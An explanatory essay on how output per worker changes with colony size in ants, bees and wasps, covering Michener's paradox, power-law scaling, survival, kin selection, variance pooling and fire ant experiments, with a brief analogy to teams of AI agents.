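# Colony size and output per worker in social insects, and what it suggests about collectives of AI agents

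## What colony efficiency means and how it is measured

Social insects live in colonies in which a few individuals reproduce and many work. Ants, honey bees, bumble bees, yellowjackets and paper wasps all belong to the order Hymenoptera, and their colonies range from two females in a hollow twig to a hive of 60,000 bees. Since the 1950s biologists have asked whether a worker in a large colony achieves more or less than a worker in a small one. The American entomologist Charles Michener reported in 1964 that workers in large colonies achieve less, and most of the field accepted this for decades.

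People who build AI systems now face a similar question. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task with some independence, and a developer can run many copies at once. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working simultaneously in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The ten-thousandth agent may not add as much as the tenth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that the abilities of collectives of agents grow in proportion to their size, or faster.

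Insect colonies are a much older example than AI collectives of what happens when a group grows, and some AI researchers already draw on them. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, notes that biologists often treat a colony as a single "superorganism". *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) cites ants, which have about 250,000 neurons each and together find short routes and good nest sites. The paper studies a network of 1.6 million registered AI agents, which could not sustain a discussion among several parties. The analogy is loose, because a colony's product is offspring and natural selection shaped its workers, while a team of agents produces whatever someone has asked for. But both have a number of members and a total output, so output per member can be calculated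 in the same way.

### The colony and its cycle

A typical colony has one or more queens, which lay eggs, and a larger number of workers, which are females that mostly do not reproduce but gather food, build and guard the nest, and feed the young. The eggs, larvae and pupae they care for are called the brood. Some of the brood grow into more workers. Others become reproductives, the males and new queens (called gynes) that mate and start the next generation of colonies. A colony leaves descendants mainly through its reproductives, so biologists would ideally count or weigh those.

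Colonies pass through a founding stage, a growth (or "ergonomic") stage and a reproductive stage. *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* (Amsalem, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple form of this cycle in bumble bees. A mated queen survives the winter alone, lays eggs, and does every job herself until her first worker emerges. After that she only lays eggs. She monopolises reproduction for four to five weeks, and most of the gynes (future queens) and males appear towards the end of the season, after which the colony dies. Honey bee colonies and many ant colonies live for years and alternate between rearing workers and rearing reproductives. Founding also varies between species. In some wasps several females start a nest together, and honey bees send out whole swarms.

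In an annual species, a colony switches abruptly from producing workers to producing reproductives. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* models this switch mathematically. In the model, the number of workers grows exponentially until the switch, and the colony's productivity is the total number of males and queens it produces afterwards. If a single party controls the timing, the switch comes at the moment that maximises this total.

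Size and stage therefore rise together, which makes efficiency hard to measure. A small colony is usually a young one that puts nearly all its effort into new workers. A large colony is usually older and also has males and gynes to feed. Factors other than the number of workers also affect output. When Amsalem and colleagues moved all the brood from five bumble bee colonies into five others, the colonies with double brood produced significantly more gynes, regardless of how many workers they had. In a second experiment, they held colonies at 30 or 90 workers and found no effect on the production of reproductives, but this was a weak test because only one of the 15 colonies reared any gynes.

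### Productivity and efficiency

The standard definitions now come from *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera* (Jeanne, Loope and colleagues, 2022), a review of the whole debate. Productivity is whatever the colony's effort yields, including brood, reproductives, stored food and the nest. Per-capita productivity is a measured output divided by the number of adult females that produced it. Efficiency is the colony's total output divided by its total input over a fixed time. Per-capita productivity equals efficiency only if the measurement is complete, which it usually isn't.

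Jeanne and colleagues give an invented example in which each worker brings home enough food either to rear two young or to maintain two adults. A growing colony with 50 workers has 100 brood, or 2.0 per worker. An older colony has 200 workers, 350 brood, and 50 adult males and gynes that eat but do no work. Its per-capita productivity is lower, at 1.75 brood per worker, but its efficiency is the same because the 200 workers are feeding 400 dependants, or 2.0 each.

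Ideally, both sides of the ratio would be in units of energy, making efficiency a pure number, as it is for an engine. Almost nobody can measure this over a colony's whole life. The next best measure is the weight of brood produced per worker per day. Weight matters because a pupa represents far more food than an egg, and in many species a gyne represents far more than a worker. Time matters because larger groups often reach a given stage sooner, which a tally taken at that stage would miss. *Some effects of group size on the output of beginning nests* (Clouse, 2001) found that restarted nests of the paper wasp *Mischocyttarus mexicanus* took about 25 days to bring a first larva to pupation with fewer than four females, and 22 days with more.

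Clouse's nests also show how much the choice of unit can matter. Among the ten or eleven surviving nests founded by groups of females, the number of cells added per female per day was not significantly related to group size. The number of offspring added per female rose with group size (a rank correlation of 0.71), while the weight of offspring added per female fell (−0.61). With so few nests, any one of these results could be due to chance, but Clouse's explanation, which fits all three, is that small groups concentrate food on their oldest larva, to get one adult daughter on guard quickly, and lay few further eggs.

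Most studies nevertheless use a stand-in, typically the number of brood or brood cells when the nest is collected, and these stand-ins have misled people. They do so because direct measurement requires marking every worker and every reproductive as it emerges, from the first weeks to the end of the season. Morgan Webb did this with bumble bees in housed field colonies in 1961, but the method works only where the observer can reach the nest every day or house the colony artificially. For many species, the only way to get any data is to dig up the colony once.

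Efficiency also differs from the number of offspring a founding female can expect to leave. In Clouse's main set of nests, 80% failed within 20 days. Jeanne and colleagues exclude failed colonies because they want to know how well a living colony turns work into offspring. Clouse argues that an estimate of a female's prospects has to count each failure as zero. A large group can be less efficient per head and still offer a female better prospects if small groups usually die.

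### The scaling exponent

To compare colonies of very different sizes, researchers often fit a power law:

total output = constant × N^b

Here N is colony size and b is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(total) = log(constant) + b × log(N), so b is the slope of a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Dividing the total by N gives output per head, which varies as N^(b−1). If b is 1, the total grows in proportion to colony size (isometric scaling) and output per head is the same in colonies of any size. If b is below 1, the total grows more slowly than colony size (hypometric scaling) and output per head falls as colonies get larger, while if b is above 1, output per head rises.

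| Exponent b | Total output, colony 10 times larger | Output per head, 10 times larger | Output per head, 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 56% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 times | 89% | 79% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 100% |

Exponents of 0.95 and 0.75 both count as "declining efficiency" in a significance test, despite the large difference between them. With a few dozen colonies of similar size, it can also be hard to tell 0.95 from 1.

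In *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers removed roughly none, a quarter or half of the newly emerged workers from nests of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. Twelve of the 20 nests survived to produce reproductives. The exponent, measured as the slope of log reproductives on log workers, did not differ significantly from 1, so output per worker looked constant. But when they plotted reproductives against the *share* of young females that stayed to help, the curve bent upwards, because early helpers raise more helpers, who then raise reproductives. An exponent of 1 for the number of workers can therefore occur alongside increasing returns to the share of females that help.

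The exponent also depends on who is counted. If a queen contributes a fixed amount and all workers contribute equally, output per worker falls as the colony grows, because the queen's contribution is divided among more workers. Jeanne and colleagues note this bias in the insect data. Zarov and colleagues warn of it in their AI teams, where lines of code grew as N^0.41 for one to eight hired specialists. N excluded the lead agent, and they calculate that this omission alone would give an apparent exponent of about 0.73 even if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team.

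Whether a larger colony is more efficient also depends on which input its output is divided by. *Scaling of work and energy use in social insect colonies* (Fewell and Harrison, 2016) reviews evidence that larger colonies use less energy per gram, while their efficiency at producing brood stays constant or improves. Suppose that brood rises in proportion to the number of workers, N, but energy use rises only as N^0.8. A colony ten times larger then produces the same amount of brood per worker but 58% more per unit of energy.

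### Falling averages, saturation and decline

People use "diminishing returns" for several different things. The average output is the total divided by the number of workers. The marginal output is what one more worker adds. Saturation is the point at which one more worker adds nothing, and beyond it the total may fall because extra workers get in the way.

Average output per worker can fall while marginal output, the amount each additional worker adds, stays constant. If a queen alone produces 10 units and each worker adds 1, output per worker is 2 with ten workers and 1.1 with a hundred.

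Under a power law with b = 0.75, average and marginal output both fall as the group grows, since marginal output is always three quarters of the average, but neither reaches zero. If 100 workers produce 100 units, 1,000 workers produce 562, 10,000 produce 3,162 and 100,000 produce 17,783. Output per worker drops by more than four fifths over that range, while total output keeps rising. A falling average is therefore no evidence that a group has reached a useful limit. Adding a member is worthwhile if its marginal output exceeds the resources it uses.

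Removing a worker is the direct way to measure marginal output. Jeanne and colleagues describe how Brand and Chapuisat (2014) removed single helpers from nests of the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae*. In nests with one to three helpers, each additional helper accounted for 0.72 extra offspring on average, or nearly 1 after a correction for the greater weight of reproductives. An extra helper added less in larger nests. *Predictors of nest growth* reports that an added female also contributes less to nest growth in larger groups of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. The most likely reason is that residents work less when another female joins. Limits on the dominant female's ability to produce offspring may also contribute.

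Output saturates only when something limits it. The British ant biologist Michael Brian set such a limit in a 1953 laboratory experiment by giving groups of 5 to 320 ants 50 larvae each to rear. A group of 320 workers could therefore rear at most 50 larvae, or 0.16 per worker. Theorists sometimes build a limit into their models as well. *The evolution of eusociality* examines an earlier model in which a queen's birth rate jumps once her group reaches a threshold size and then stays flat, so additional workers are useful only as replacements. In the main lineages of wasps and bees with simple societies, however, the rate normally rises gradually from the first worker or two, often linearly.

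The most serious case is when total output peaks and then declines as colonies grow, but in Michener's data total output rose with colony size in all 18 species. A peak in total output is easy to confuse with a peak in output per female. In several of the twig-nesting bees that Jeanne and colleagues list, output per female is highest in nests of two to five females, but a sixth female can still increase the nest's total. If three females rear four young each and six rear three each, output per female falls by a quarter while the total rises from 12 young to 18.

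A power law with a positive exponent has no ceiling or peak, so fitting one rules out saturation in advance. Some researchers instead fit a curve with a squared term, which can rise to a peak and then fall, but a peak beyond the largest colony in the sample is only an extrapolation.

### Within a species and between species

These comparisons assume that the colonies differ in little besides size. That assumption is best met by colonies of one species at the same stage of development, and Jeanne and colleagues restrict their review to studies that compare such colonies. Following one colony as it grows does not isolate the effect of size, because the colony's priorities also change.

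Comparisons between species answer yet another question. Species with large colonies may also differ from species with small ones in body size, diet, nest and timetable, and pooling them can produce a trend that exists within none of them. For example, one species might have colonies of 10 to 100 workers and rear three brood per worker at every size, while another has colonies of 1,000 to 10,000 and always rears one. The exponent within each species is exactly 1, but a line joining the middles of the two clusters gives an exponent of 0.76. Michener knew of this problem, but he had too few colonies of any one species of swarm-founding wasp, and he combined eleven species in one of his plots.

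## Michener's finding of 1964 and the first explanations

### Brian's ants

Michael Brian was among the first to measure how efficiency changes with colony size, using ants of the genus *Myrmica*. In an account of the genus, Elmes describes them as very common in the temperate northern hemisphere, up to 10 mm long, with workers of a single form. Because the workers share one form, counting them gives a fair measure of a colony's labour. In a species with big soldiers and tiny nurses, a hundred workers from one colony may be a quite different workforce from a hundred from another.

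In 1950 Brian reported the number and weight of larvae per worker in 12 colonies of *Myrmica rubra* that had survived the winter. In the 1953 experiment, Brian gave every group 50 larvae, whatever its size, and recorded their weight gain after 11 days, the number metamorphosing after 17 and the number still alive after 25. According to Clouse, this early work showed a decline per worker on every measure: weight of offspring, number of larvae and number of pupae. A 1956 paper was already about the causes of "worker inefficiency".

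The experiment therefore shows what happens when more and more workers tend a fixed amount of brood. A growing colony differs because its queen can lay more eggs.

### Michener's eighteen species

After Brian's study of one kind of ant, Charles Michener was the first to review the literature on the Hymenoptera as a whole and ask how efficiency changes with colony size within species. According to Jeanne and colleagues, he aimed in his 1964 paper to show that something in the insects' behaviour makes efficiency depend on colony size, and to explain how colonies and a non-reproducing worker caste could have evolved.

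For each data set, Michener plotted a colony's output, usually the brood in the nest at the time of collection, against the number of adult females found there. He then calculated the output per female. Most of the data came from other people's work, including C. L. Farrar's censuses of managed honey bee hives in Massachusetts and the many wasp nests that Richards and Richards had collected in Guyana. Michener added his own records of three sweat bee species.

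| Insects | Colonies | Output counted | Output per female in larger colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat bee *Ruizantheda divaricata* | 9 | Cells with eggs, small larvae or pollen | No trend |
| Sweat bee *Augochloropsis sparsilis* | 38–77 | Same | Lower |
| Sweat bee *Lasioglossum imitatum* | 109 | Same | Lower |
| Sweat bee *Lasioglossum rhytidophorum* | 69 | Same | Lower |
| Bumble bee *Bombus pensylvanicus* | 24 | All workers, males and gynes reared | Higher |
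| Honey bee | About 66 in May, 51 in summer | Sealed brood cells | Lower |
| Two swarm-founding wasps (*Polybia*) | 20 | Cells with eggs | Lower |
| Eleven swarm-founding wasps, pooled | 49 | Cells with eggs | Lower |
| Ant *Myrmica rubra* | 12, plus laboratory groups | Larvae | Lower |

Total output rose with colony size in all 18 species, and output per female fell in all but two. The evidence for this decline is weaker than 16 separate results would be, because Michener had to plot 11 of the species together. These were swarm-founding wasps with an average of four or five nests each. Only the other seven species had their own data sets, and five of them showed the decline.

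Michener wanted to measure the ability of a colony's females to produce reproductives, but almost none of the data sets recorded reproductives. He used brood instead, reasoning that a colony that is good at producing workers should also be good at producing males and queens. This is a reasonable guess, since a larva needs food and care whatever it turns into. Michener supported it with Morgan Webb's season-long records of bumble bees. For the wasps he counted only eggs, on the grounds that eggs are recent and therefore the work of females still on the nest.

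Webb's bumble bees were the only insects in the paper with a count of reproductives over most of the season. They were also one of the two exceptions, since their reproductives per worker rose with colony size. Jeanne and colleagues fitted a straight line to Webb's 24 colonies, with reproductives per worker equal to −0.092 + 0.0113 × the number of workers. By that fit, a colony that rears 50 workers in a season produces about 24 reproductives, and one that rears 100 produces about 104. The line accounts for about half of the variation between colonies, and it shifts from year to year, but the upward slope is clear. The bumble bee result alone can't refute the rest of the table, but it weakens the case for using brood as a stand-in for reproductives, because the two had never been compared in any of the species that showed a decline.

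Michener also warned that data from colonies at different stages mix the effect of size with the effects of season and age. Most of the data sets had this problem, as Jeanne and colleagues argued much later. Michener still took the decline as evidence of "social patterns causing higher efficiency per female the smaller the group".

One suggested pattern was that workers in a large group get in one another's way or work at cross purposes. Censuses could not test this, because they contain no observations of anyone working. They also can't distinguish it from the possibility that each worker simply works less. Residents do seem to work less in larger groups of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*, but newcomers do not. *Predictors of nest growth* cites evidence that newcomers, if anything, work harder than the subordinates already there.

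### The paradox

Suppose a female nesting alone rears five young, while a group of ten rears 30, or three per female. Ten females nesting alone would rear 50. If a female can choose, and nothing else differs, an inherited tendency to nest alone will spread. More generally, selection should reduce colony size to whatever size gives the highest output per female. If that size is one, social life should disappear. But ants, bees and wasps have lived in large colonies for many millions of years.

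The decline in brood per worker is a paradox only if two conditions hold. First, the colony must have become less efficient, and not just changed what it produces, for example by starting to feed males or store honey. Second, the amount of brood must reflect the number of descendants the colony will leave. According to most of the early explanations, the second condition fails because a young wasp in a large nest can be expected to leave more descendants than one in a small nest.

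The puzzle also depends on who has a choice. A honey bee worker can't leave and found a colony. Her mother, whose offspring fill the hive, gains from every extra worker as long as total output keeps rising, as it did in all of Michener's species. For such insects, the puzzle is when a colony should divide. If 1,000 workers together rear 2,000 brood, and two colonies of 500 would rear 1,500 each, selection should favour colonies that split early and stay small. An explanation of why a wasp joins her sister despite falling output per worker may therefore not explain when a hive swarms.

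### From a pattern to a rule

Biologists soon treated the pattern as settled. The ant biologist Edward O. Wilson called it the "reproductivity effect" in 1971 and an "anti-social factor" in 1975. Michener called it a rule in 1974. It became "Michener's paradox" in 1991, and a standard text on ants listed it in 1995 as a general feature of insect colonies. Jeanne and colleagues found that hundreds of papers had cited Michener's 1964 paper, mostly without criticism.

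New data seemed to confirm Michener's finding. Clouse's 2001 table of earlier measurements has 26 entries, of which 20 show a decline with group size, four show no significant trend and two show a rise. The table offers less independent support than these counts suggest, because seven of the 20 declines are Michener's own data sets and 15 of the 26 entries concern paper wasps, mostly small groups of females starting a nest. Exceptions also tended to be overlooked. For example, the table lists a decline for *Ruizantheda divaricata*, under its older name, although Michener had found none.

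Clouse thought the decline should not have surprised anyone, because adding more of one input while the others stay fixed normally achieves less with each addition. A wasp nest has one main egg-layer and a limited hunting area, so a fifth helper adds less than a second. In a few wasp species the second female adds more than the first, but later females follow the usual pattern. Clouse treats average output as if it were marginal output, but the argument still holds because the average also falls whenever newcomers add less than the current average.

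Diminishing returns can therefore produce Michener's curve even if colony members don't interfere with one another. But the paradox remains, because a wasp that would add one young to her sister's nest and could rear three of her own should still leave.

### Survival

The oldest answer, which Michener already gave in 1964, is that larger colonies are more likely to survive. What selection acts on is then the product

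expected output per female = output per female in surviving colonies × probability of survival

and this can rise while the first factor falls. The numbers below are invented.

| Females on the nest | Young per female, if the nest survives | Nests that survive | Expected young per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |

A female does best in a group of four. A larger group is better for her only if survival improves by a bigger factor than output per head declines. Going from one female to four, survival triples while output per head falls by a third. Going from four to eight, survival improves by a factor of only 1.17, and output per head falls by a quarter. Anyone who collected only living nests would miss the differences in survival. They would see output per female drop by half between one female and eight, and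 would conclude that a female should nest alone. Better survival can favor larger groups only up to a point, because it can't exceed 100%. Once nearly every colony survives, it can't offset a further decline in output per head.

There are good reasons to expect the effect in small nests. A lone paper wasp can't guard her nest while she forages, so for part of every day it is open to ants, birds and other wasps that eat the larvae or take the nest over. Clouse suspects that raiders also return more often to nests where they have succeeded before. In larger colonies, even if no workers specialise in defence, the extra workers can drive off predators and keep the nest at the right temperature for the brood. A larger colony is also more likely to survive a run of deaths among its foragers.

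Among Clouse's wasp nests that lasted until the first larva pupated, lone females added 0.96 mg of offspring a day, against 0.57 mg per female in groups that Clouse had reduced in size. Groups' nests would have to survive about 1.7 times as often as lone females' nests to make up the difference, which is quite possible in a population where most new nests fail. However, the comparison covers only about a dozen nests of each kind, and the grouped females had just lost sisters, which may have disrupted their work more than Clouse's prodding disrupted that of the lone females.

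The survival explanation failed a direct test in another paper wasp. Shakarad and Gadagkar (1995), in *Colony founding in the primitively eusocial wasp, Ropalidia marginata*, followed new colonies in Bangalore, India, for 16 months. About 35% had a single founding female, and the others had two to 22. Colonies with one founder failed more often, but not often enough to bring their average output per female below that of the groups. Hornet predation appeared not to depend on group size. Groups were, however, taken over by other wasps less often, and their helpers had a chance to succeed the queen.

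### The missing nests

Michener's data came only from colonies that were alive when counted. Leaving out failed nests hides a female's real prospects and can also distort the estimate of efficiency.

If inefficient nests are the ones that fail, and small nests fail most often, then the small nests that survive are more efficient than small nests in general. For example, half of all lone females might be able to rear six young each and the other half only two, with the second half dying out before the census. The census would then give six young per lone female, although the average for all of them is four. Large groups nearly all survive, so their figure would not be inflated in this way. Part of the decline in output per worker would then come from the sampling rather than from how workers behave. Jeanne and colleagues point out that nobody knows how strongly failure depends on efficiency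 in any species, although they doubt that the two are unrelated. If nests fail at random, as when a large animal destroys them regardless of their efficiency, leaving out the failures does not bias the estimate.

### Relatives and weaker females

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton published the theory of kin selection, which gave another possible answer. A worker passes on copies of her genes through relatives as well as through her own young, so she may gain as much by rearing a few relatives as by rearing several offspring. In Hymenoptera, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so sisters with the same father all inherit the same genes from him. On average, full sisters share three quarters of their genes by descent, while a mother and daughter share half. A female therefore passes on as many copies of her genes, on average, by adding two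 full sisters to her mother's nest as by rearing three daughters of her own.

A worker shares three quarters of her genes with her full sisters but only a quarter with her brothers. If she rears equal numbers of each, the average is one half, the same as with her own offspring, so relatedness doesn't make up for a decline in output per head. When females found a nest together, a helper rears her sister's young, with whom she shares only three eighths of her genes even if the two females are full sisters. To pass on as many genes as she would by nesting alone, she has to add a third more young than she could have reared herself. Kin selection therefore makes a decline in output per head harder to explain.

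Relatedness is lower still in *Mischocyttarus mexicanus*, the wasp that Clouse studied. Females on the same nest are significantly less related than full sisters, probably because one queen often replaces another. Clouse concluded that this rules out perhaps the most elegant explanation for their cooperation. Relatedness determines how much a niece counts relative to a daughter, but it can't by itself make a large group the better choice.

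Another possible explanation is that the females who join groups are weaker. The paradox Michener described depends on comparing the average group member with the average lone female, as if the two were interchangeable. Suppose instead that a strong female rears six young alone and a weak one rears two, while together they rear nine. Output per head falls from six to 4.5, which looks like a loss if the pair is compared with a lone (and therefore strong) female. But the weak female adds three young to the strong one's six, one more than she would have reared alone.

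Some evidence supports this. In some populations of *M. mexicanus*, lone founders are bigger than even the top-ranking females in groups. In *Ropalidia marginata*, a helper left alone on a nest in the field rears much less brood than a female that chose to nest alone. The helper lays eggs at the same rate, and in a cage with unlimited food she does as well as a queen, so the difference probably comes from foraging.

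Clouse tried to eliminate the females' choice of group altogether. This did not work in the first set of nests, because nests that started out large stayed larger after the removals. It worked better with nests that Clouse had cut down and let the wasps rebuild. In those nests, group size after the manipulation was unrelated to group size before it, and output per female showed no significant relationship with group size on any of four measures. This result is expected if the usual decline comes from which females join which groups. But the evidence is weak, because with about 15 surviving nests a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The explanation also applies only to species in which females choose their group, so it does not explain why the larger honey bee hives in Michener's data had fewer sealed brood cells per bee.

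### Wenzel and Pickering's variance argument

In 1991 John Wenzel and John Pickering proposed an answer that does not depend on predators, relatives or differences between females. In *Evolution of sociality by natural selection on variances in reproductive fitness* (2007), Stevens, Hogendoorn and Schwarz set out the reasoning and tested it on a bee species.

Foraging is partly luck. Treat each forager's catch over some period as a random draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If n foragers hunt independently and pool what they bring home, the average catch per forager still has mean μ, but

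standard deviation of the average catch = σ / √n

With four foragers, the spread of the average catch is half that of one forager, and with 100 it is a tenth. Wenzel and Pickering attributed the benefit to the central limit theorem, but the 1/√n decrease follows from independence alone. The theorem adds that the distribution of the average comes closer to a normal, bell-shaped one, even when single catches are very lopsided.

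This matters because a colony has to lay its eggs before it knows how much food will arrive. Laying many eggs lets it use all the food in a good period but loses larvae in a bad one, which Wenzel and Pickering called a "no wasted food" strategy. Under the opposite strategy, "no wasted brood", the colony lays few eggs, so the larvae are safe but some food goes unused in good periods. A colony with a predictable income can come close to avoiding both kinds of waste.

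In this example with invented numbers, each forager brings home 10 units of food on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and every colony rears enough brood to need 8 units per forager. Larvae go hungry whenever the average catch per forager falls below 8 units. The probabilities below assume a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for the smallest groups.

| Foragers | Standard deviation of average catch | Chance of a food shortage |
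|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 37% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.04% |

Under the harsh assumption that a shortage kills the whole brood, a lone forager succeeds 63% of the time and a group of 25 succeeds 95% of the time. The group could start with a third less brood per head and still do as well as the lone forager, so the effect could offset a substantial decline, at least in small groups. Going from 25 foragers to 100 brings a further gain of only 5%, and beyond that there is almost no risk left to remove. A decline that continued from 1,000 workers to 50,000 would need some other explanation.

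The argument also needs several things to be true of the insects. The colony must share its food among the brood. More females must mean more foraging trips, either because more of them forage or because some can forage full time while others guard and clean. And the foragers' luck must be independent, which is the most doubtful assumption. Rain keeps everyone at home, and nestmates that hunt in the same patch find it empty together. If the correlation between any two foragers' catches is ρ, the standard deviation of the average becomes

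σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

which never falls below σ√ρ however large the group. With ρ = 0.25, an unlimited number of foragers gives no more certainty than four independent ones would.

Stevens and colleagues add a second possible benefit, drawing on the geneticist John Gillespie's work, which showed that selection can favour less variable numbers of offspring even when the average stays the same. A line whose members each leave four young every season has 16 descendants after two seasons, while a line whose members each leave one and then seven has only seven, although both average four. But this large effect requires a bad season to affect all carriers of a trait at once, and pooling food gives little protection from that kind of season. Pooling evens out luck that differs from nest to nest, which mostly averages out in a large population anyway. Losing fewer larvae to starvation is probably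 the more important benefit.

Fronhofer et al. make a related case for sharing. They place Wenzel and Pickering's paper among models that treat group living as a way to reduce risk. They argue that sharing also makes resource use more efficient, and that group members can benefit from this even when they are not closely related.

The evidence that output per head varies less in larger colonies is fairly good. Wenzel and Pickering found that larger colonies abandoned a smaller percentage of their brood, though they did not measure the variance. Shakarad and Gadagkar found that larger groups of *R. marginata* more reliably came close to the average output per female. Bouwma, Nordheim and Jeanne (2006), in *Per-capita productivity in a social wasp*, also found that output per head varied more in small colonies of a swarm-founding wasp. Lower variability does not prove that pooled foraging is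 responsible, because a well-guarded nest will also have steadier output.

Stevens and colleagues studied the Australian bee *Exoneura nigrescens*, whose brood weight closely reflects how much food the colony has collected. The females raise all their young together in an undivided burrow in a dead flower stalk and feed them gradually from a shared supply, and the larvae do not defecate until shortly before they pupate. The researchers weighed the brood of 227 nests with one to four females in late spring and early summer. In larger colonies, total brood weight varied significantly less relative to its mean, and its distribution was closer to normal. The early summer sample was less convincing by itself, with only nine nests of three females and five of four. The researchers also could not say how much the bees gained from the lower variation, because nobody knew how much losing a larva harmed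 them.

Even if this is all correct, it explains why groups persist but not why output per head declines. Pooling does not change the average catch per forager. If anything, the argument implies that output per head should rise, because a colony with a steadier food supply can safely rear more brood per forager. With the numbers above and a 5% risk of shortage, a group of four can plan for about 5 units of brood food per forager, and a group of 100 for 9.

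The *Exoneura* nests show one way it could produce a falling curve. In early spring, when the bees had laid most of their eggs, small colonies had more brood per female than large ones. Nests with one or two females then lost a significant part of their brood, while nests with three or four did not. By early summer, the number of brood per female no longer differed significantly with colony size. A biologist would therefore have found Michener's pattern in early spring but not a few months later.

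## Experiments on fire ants and swarming wasps, 1985 to 2006

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter must first bring every colony to the same stage. Walter Tschinkel's group in Florida did this with fire ants by assembling new colonies from sorted workers. Robert Jeanne's group, working in Costa Rica, did it with wasps by destroying the nests of established colonies so that the insects had to start again.

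### Fire ant colonies assembled in the laboratory

In a colony of the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, the heaviest workers can weigh more than 15 times as much as the lightest. In *Fire Ant Polymorphism*, Porter and Tschinkel (1985) tested whether this variation in size helps a colony rear brood. They made colony size a second factor because workers vary more in size in larger colonies.

The researchers collected seven large fire ant colonies, sorted the workers with a stack of sieves, and made eight small colonies from each. Four contained 0.75 g of live workers and four contained 3.0 g. At each weight, one colony had the natural mixture of worker sizes, and the other three had only small, only medium or only large workers. Based on the average weight of a worker in a mature colony, 0.75 g of the natural mixture is about 700 ants and 3.0 g is about 2,850. Every colony received one mature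 queen, constant warmth and unlimited food, and the researchers replaced workers that died to keep colony size roughly constant. After four weeks they removed the brood, then weighed what each colony produced over the next two and a half weeks.

The small colonies produced about 50% more brood per gram of workers than colonies four times as large. Since output per head varies as N^(b−1), this gives

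4^(b−1) = 1/1.5, so b = 1 − log 1.5 / log 4 ≈ 0.71

Four times as many workers therefore reared only about 2.7 times as much brood. The exponent b is rough. The paper's abstract gives the advantage of small colonies as "almost twice as much", which would make b close to 0.5. Porter and Tschinkel also dropped 21 of the 56 colonies, mostly because two of the source colonies never reared brood properly.

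The design rules out some of the usual explanations for a decline. These colonies had no soil to dig, no territory to defend and no need to search for food, and they were too small to rear many males or gynes, so the large colonies could not have been neglecting their brood for those tasks. Variety among the workers also didn't help large colonies more than small ones. At both colony sizes, colonies with the natural mixture of workers reared brood about as fast as colonies of small workers.

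Porter and Tschinkel suggested several reasons workers might become less efficient. Food and signals have further to travel in a large nest. Workers may run out of room around the brood, as Brian had found in *Myrmica*. A large colony may also keep more of its ants in reserve. But they also offered an explanation unrelated to the workers, that queens may have laid relatively fewer eggs in the larger colonies.

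Each colony had one queen, so for every worker to have the same amount of brood to rear, the queen of a 3.0 g colony would have had to lay four times as many eggs as the queen of a 0.75 g colony. Jeanne and colleagues point out that nobody measured whether she did. *Costs of task allocation with local feedback*, a later modelling paper on how colonies assign work, also treats the queen's laying rate as a short-term limit on the work available.

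The limit can't have been absolute. If all queens had laid at the same rate and the eggs had survived equally well, large and small colonies would have reared the same total, and small ones would have been four times as productive per gram. The actual ratio of 1.5 fits a queen who laid more eggs when she had more workers, but not enough to keep all of them busy. The shortage of eggs may have been worse because most of the colonies started without brood, and well-grown larvae stimulate a queen to lay. A queen who starts at a low rate probably takes longer to supply 2,850 workers than 700.

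Giving larger colonies more queens tests whether egg-laying explains the fire ant result. Hee and colleagues (2000) did this with the Argentine ant, with one queen per 1,000 workers in colonies of 1,000 to 10,000. After two months, brood per worker showed no relationship with colony size, but the experiment had only 12 colonies. Another experiment with the same species fits the egg-laying explanation less well. Luque and colleagues (2013) combined 10, 30 or 300 workers with one, three or six queens. According to Jeanne and colleagues, brood per worker fell with size in colonies with several queens but not in those with one queen. Egg-laying is a plausible cause of the fire ant result, but nobody has confirmed it.

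Porter and Tschinkel also calculated brood produced per unit of energy, and small colonies again produced 50% more. This is not independent evidence, because they calculated energy use from the sizes of the workers. A gram of workers with the same mix of sizes was therefore assigned the same energy use in a large colony as in a small one, so the calculation could not have detected any energy savings in large colonies.

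### New workers by number and by weight

Tschinkel later dug up 89 fire ant colonies in Florida over a year and published the results in 1993. According to Jeanne and colleagues, larger colonies produced fewer new workers per worker per day, but the mass and energy content of those new workers, also measured per worker per day, did not fall.

The two results differ because large colonies make bigger workers. Tschinkel's earlier paper, *Colony Growth and the Ontogeny of Worker Polymorphism in the Fire Ant* (1988), explains that a founding queen has only her own reserves to feed her first brood, and she rears many tiny workers instead of a few larger ones. Later workers are larger and vary more in size. When Porter and Tschinkel sorted workers with sieves, the average dry weight ranged from 0.29 mg in the smallest class to 2.21 mg in the largest. One of the largest workers therefore contains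 as much tissue as seven or eight of the smallest, and it lives about 50% longer.

Suppose that 1,000 workers in a small colony rear 40 new workers a day weighing 0.5 mg each, while 1,000 workers in a large colony rear 25 weighing 0.8 mg each. The number reared is more than a third lower in the large colony, but the total weight is 20 mg a day in both.

In the data that Jeanne and colleagues tabulate, Tschinkel's figures for energy output per day also show no loss of efficiency when colony size is measured by the total weight of the workers. Measuring by weight matters because the existing workers in a large colony are heavier too, so output per gram of ants could decline while output per worker held steady.

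Porter and Tschinkel weighed the brood in the laboratory, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the decline they found there. The mature colonies they collected averaged about 40 g of workers. If the exponent of 0.71 held from 3 g to 40 g, each gram of ants in a mature colony would produce less than half as much as in a 3 g colony. A decline that steep should have been visible among the 89 colonies in Tschinkel's field data, but it wasn't. The laboratory decline either came from the set-up, most likely because of the queen, or occurs only in very young colonies.

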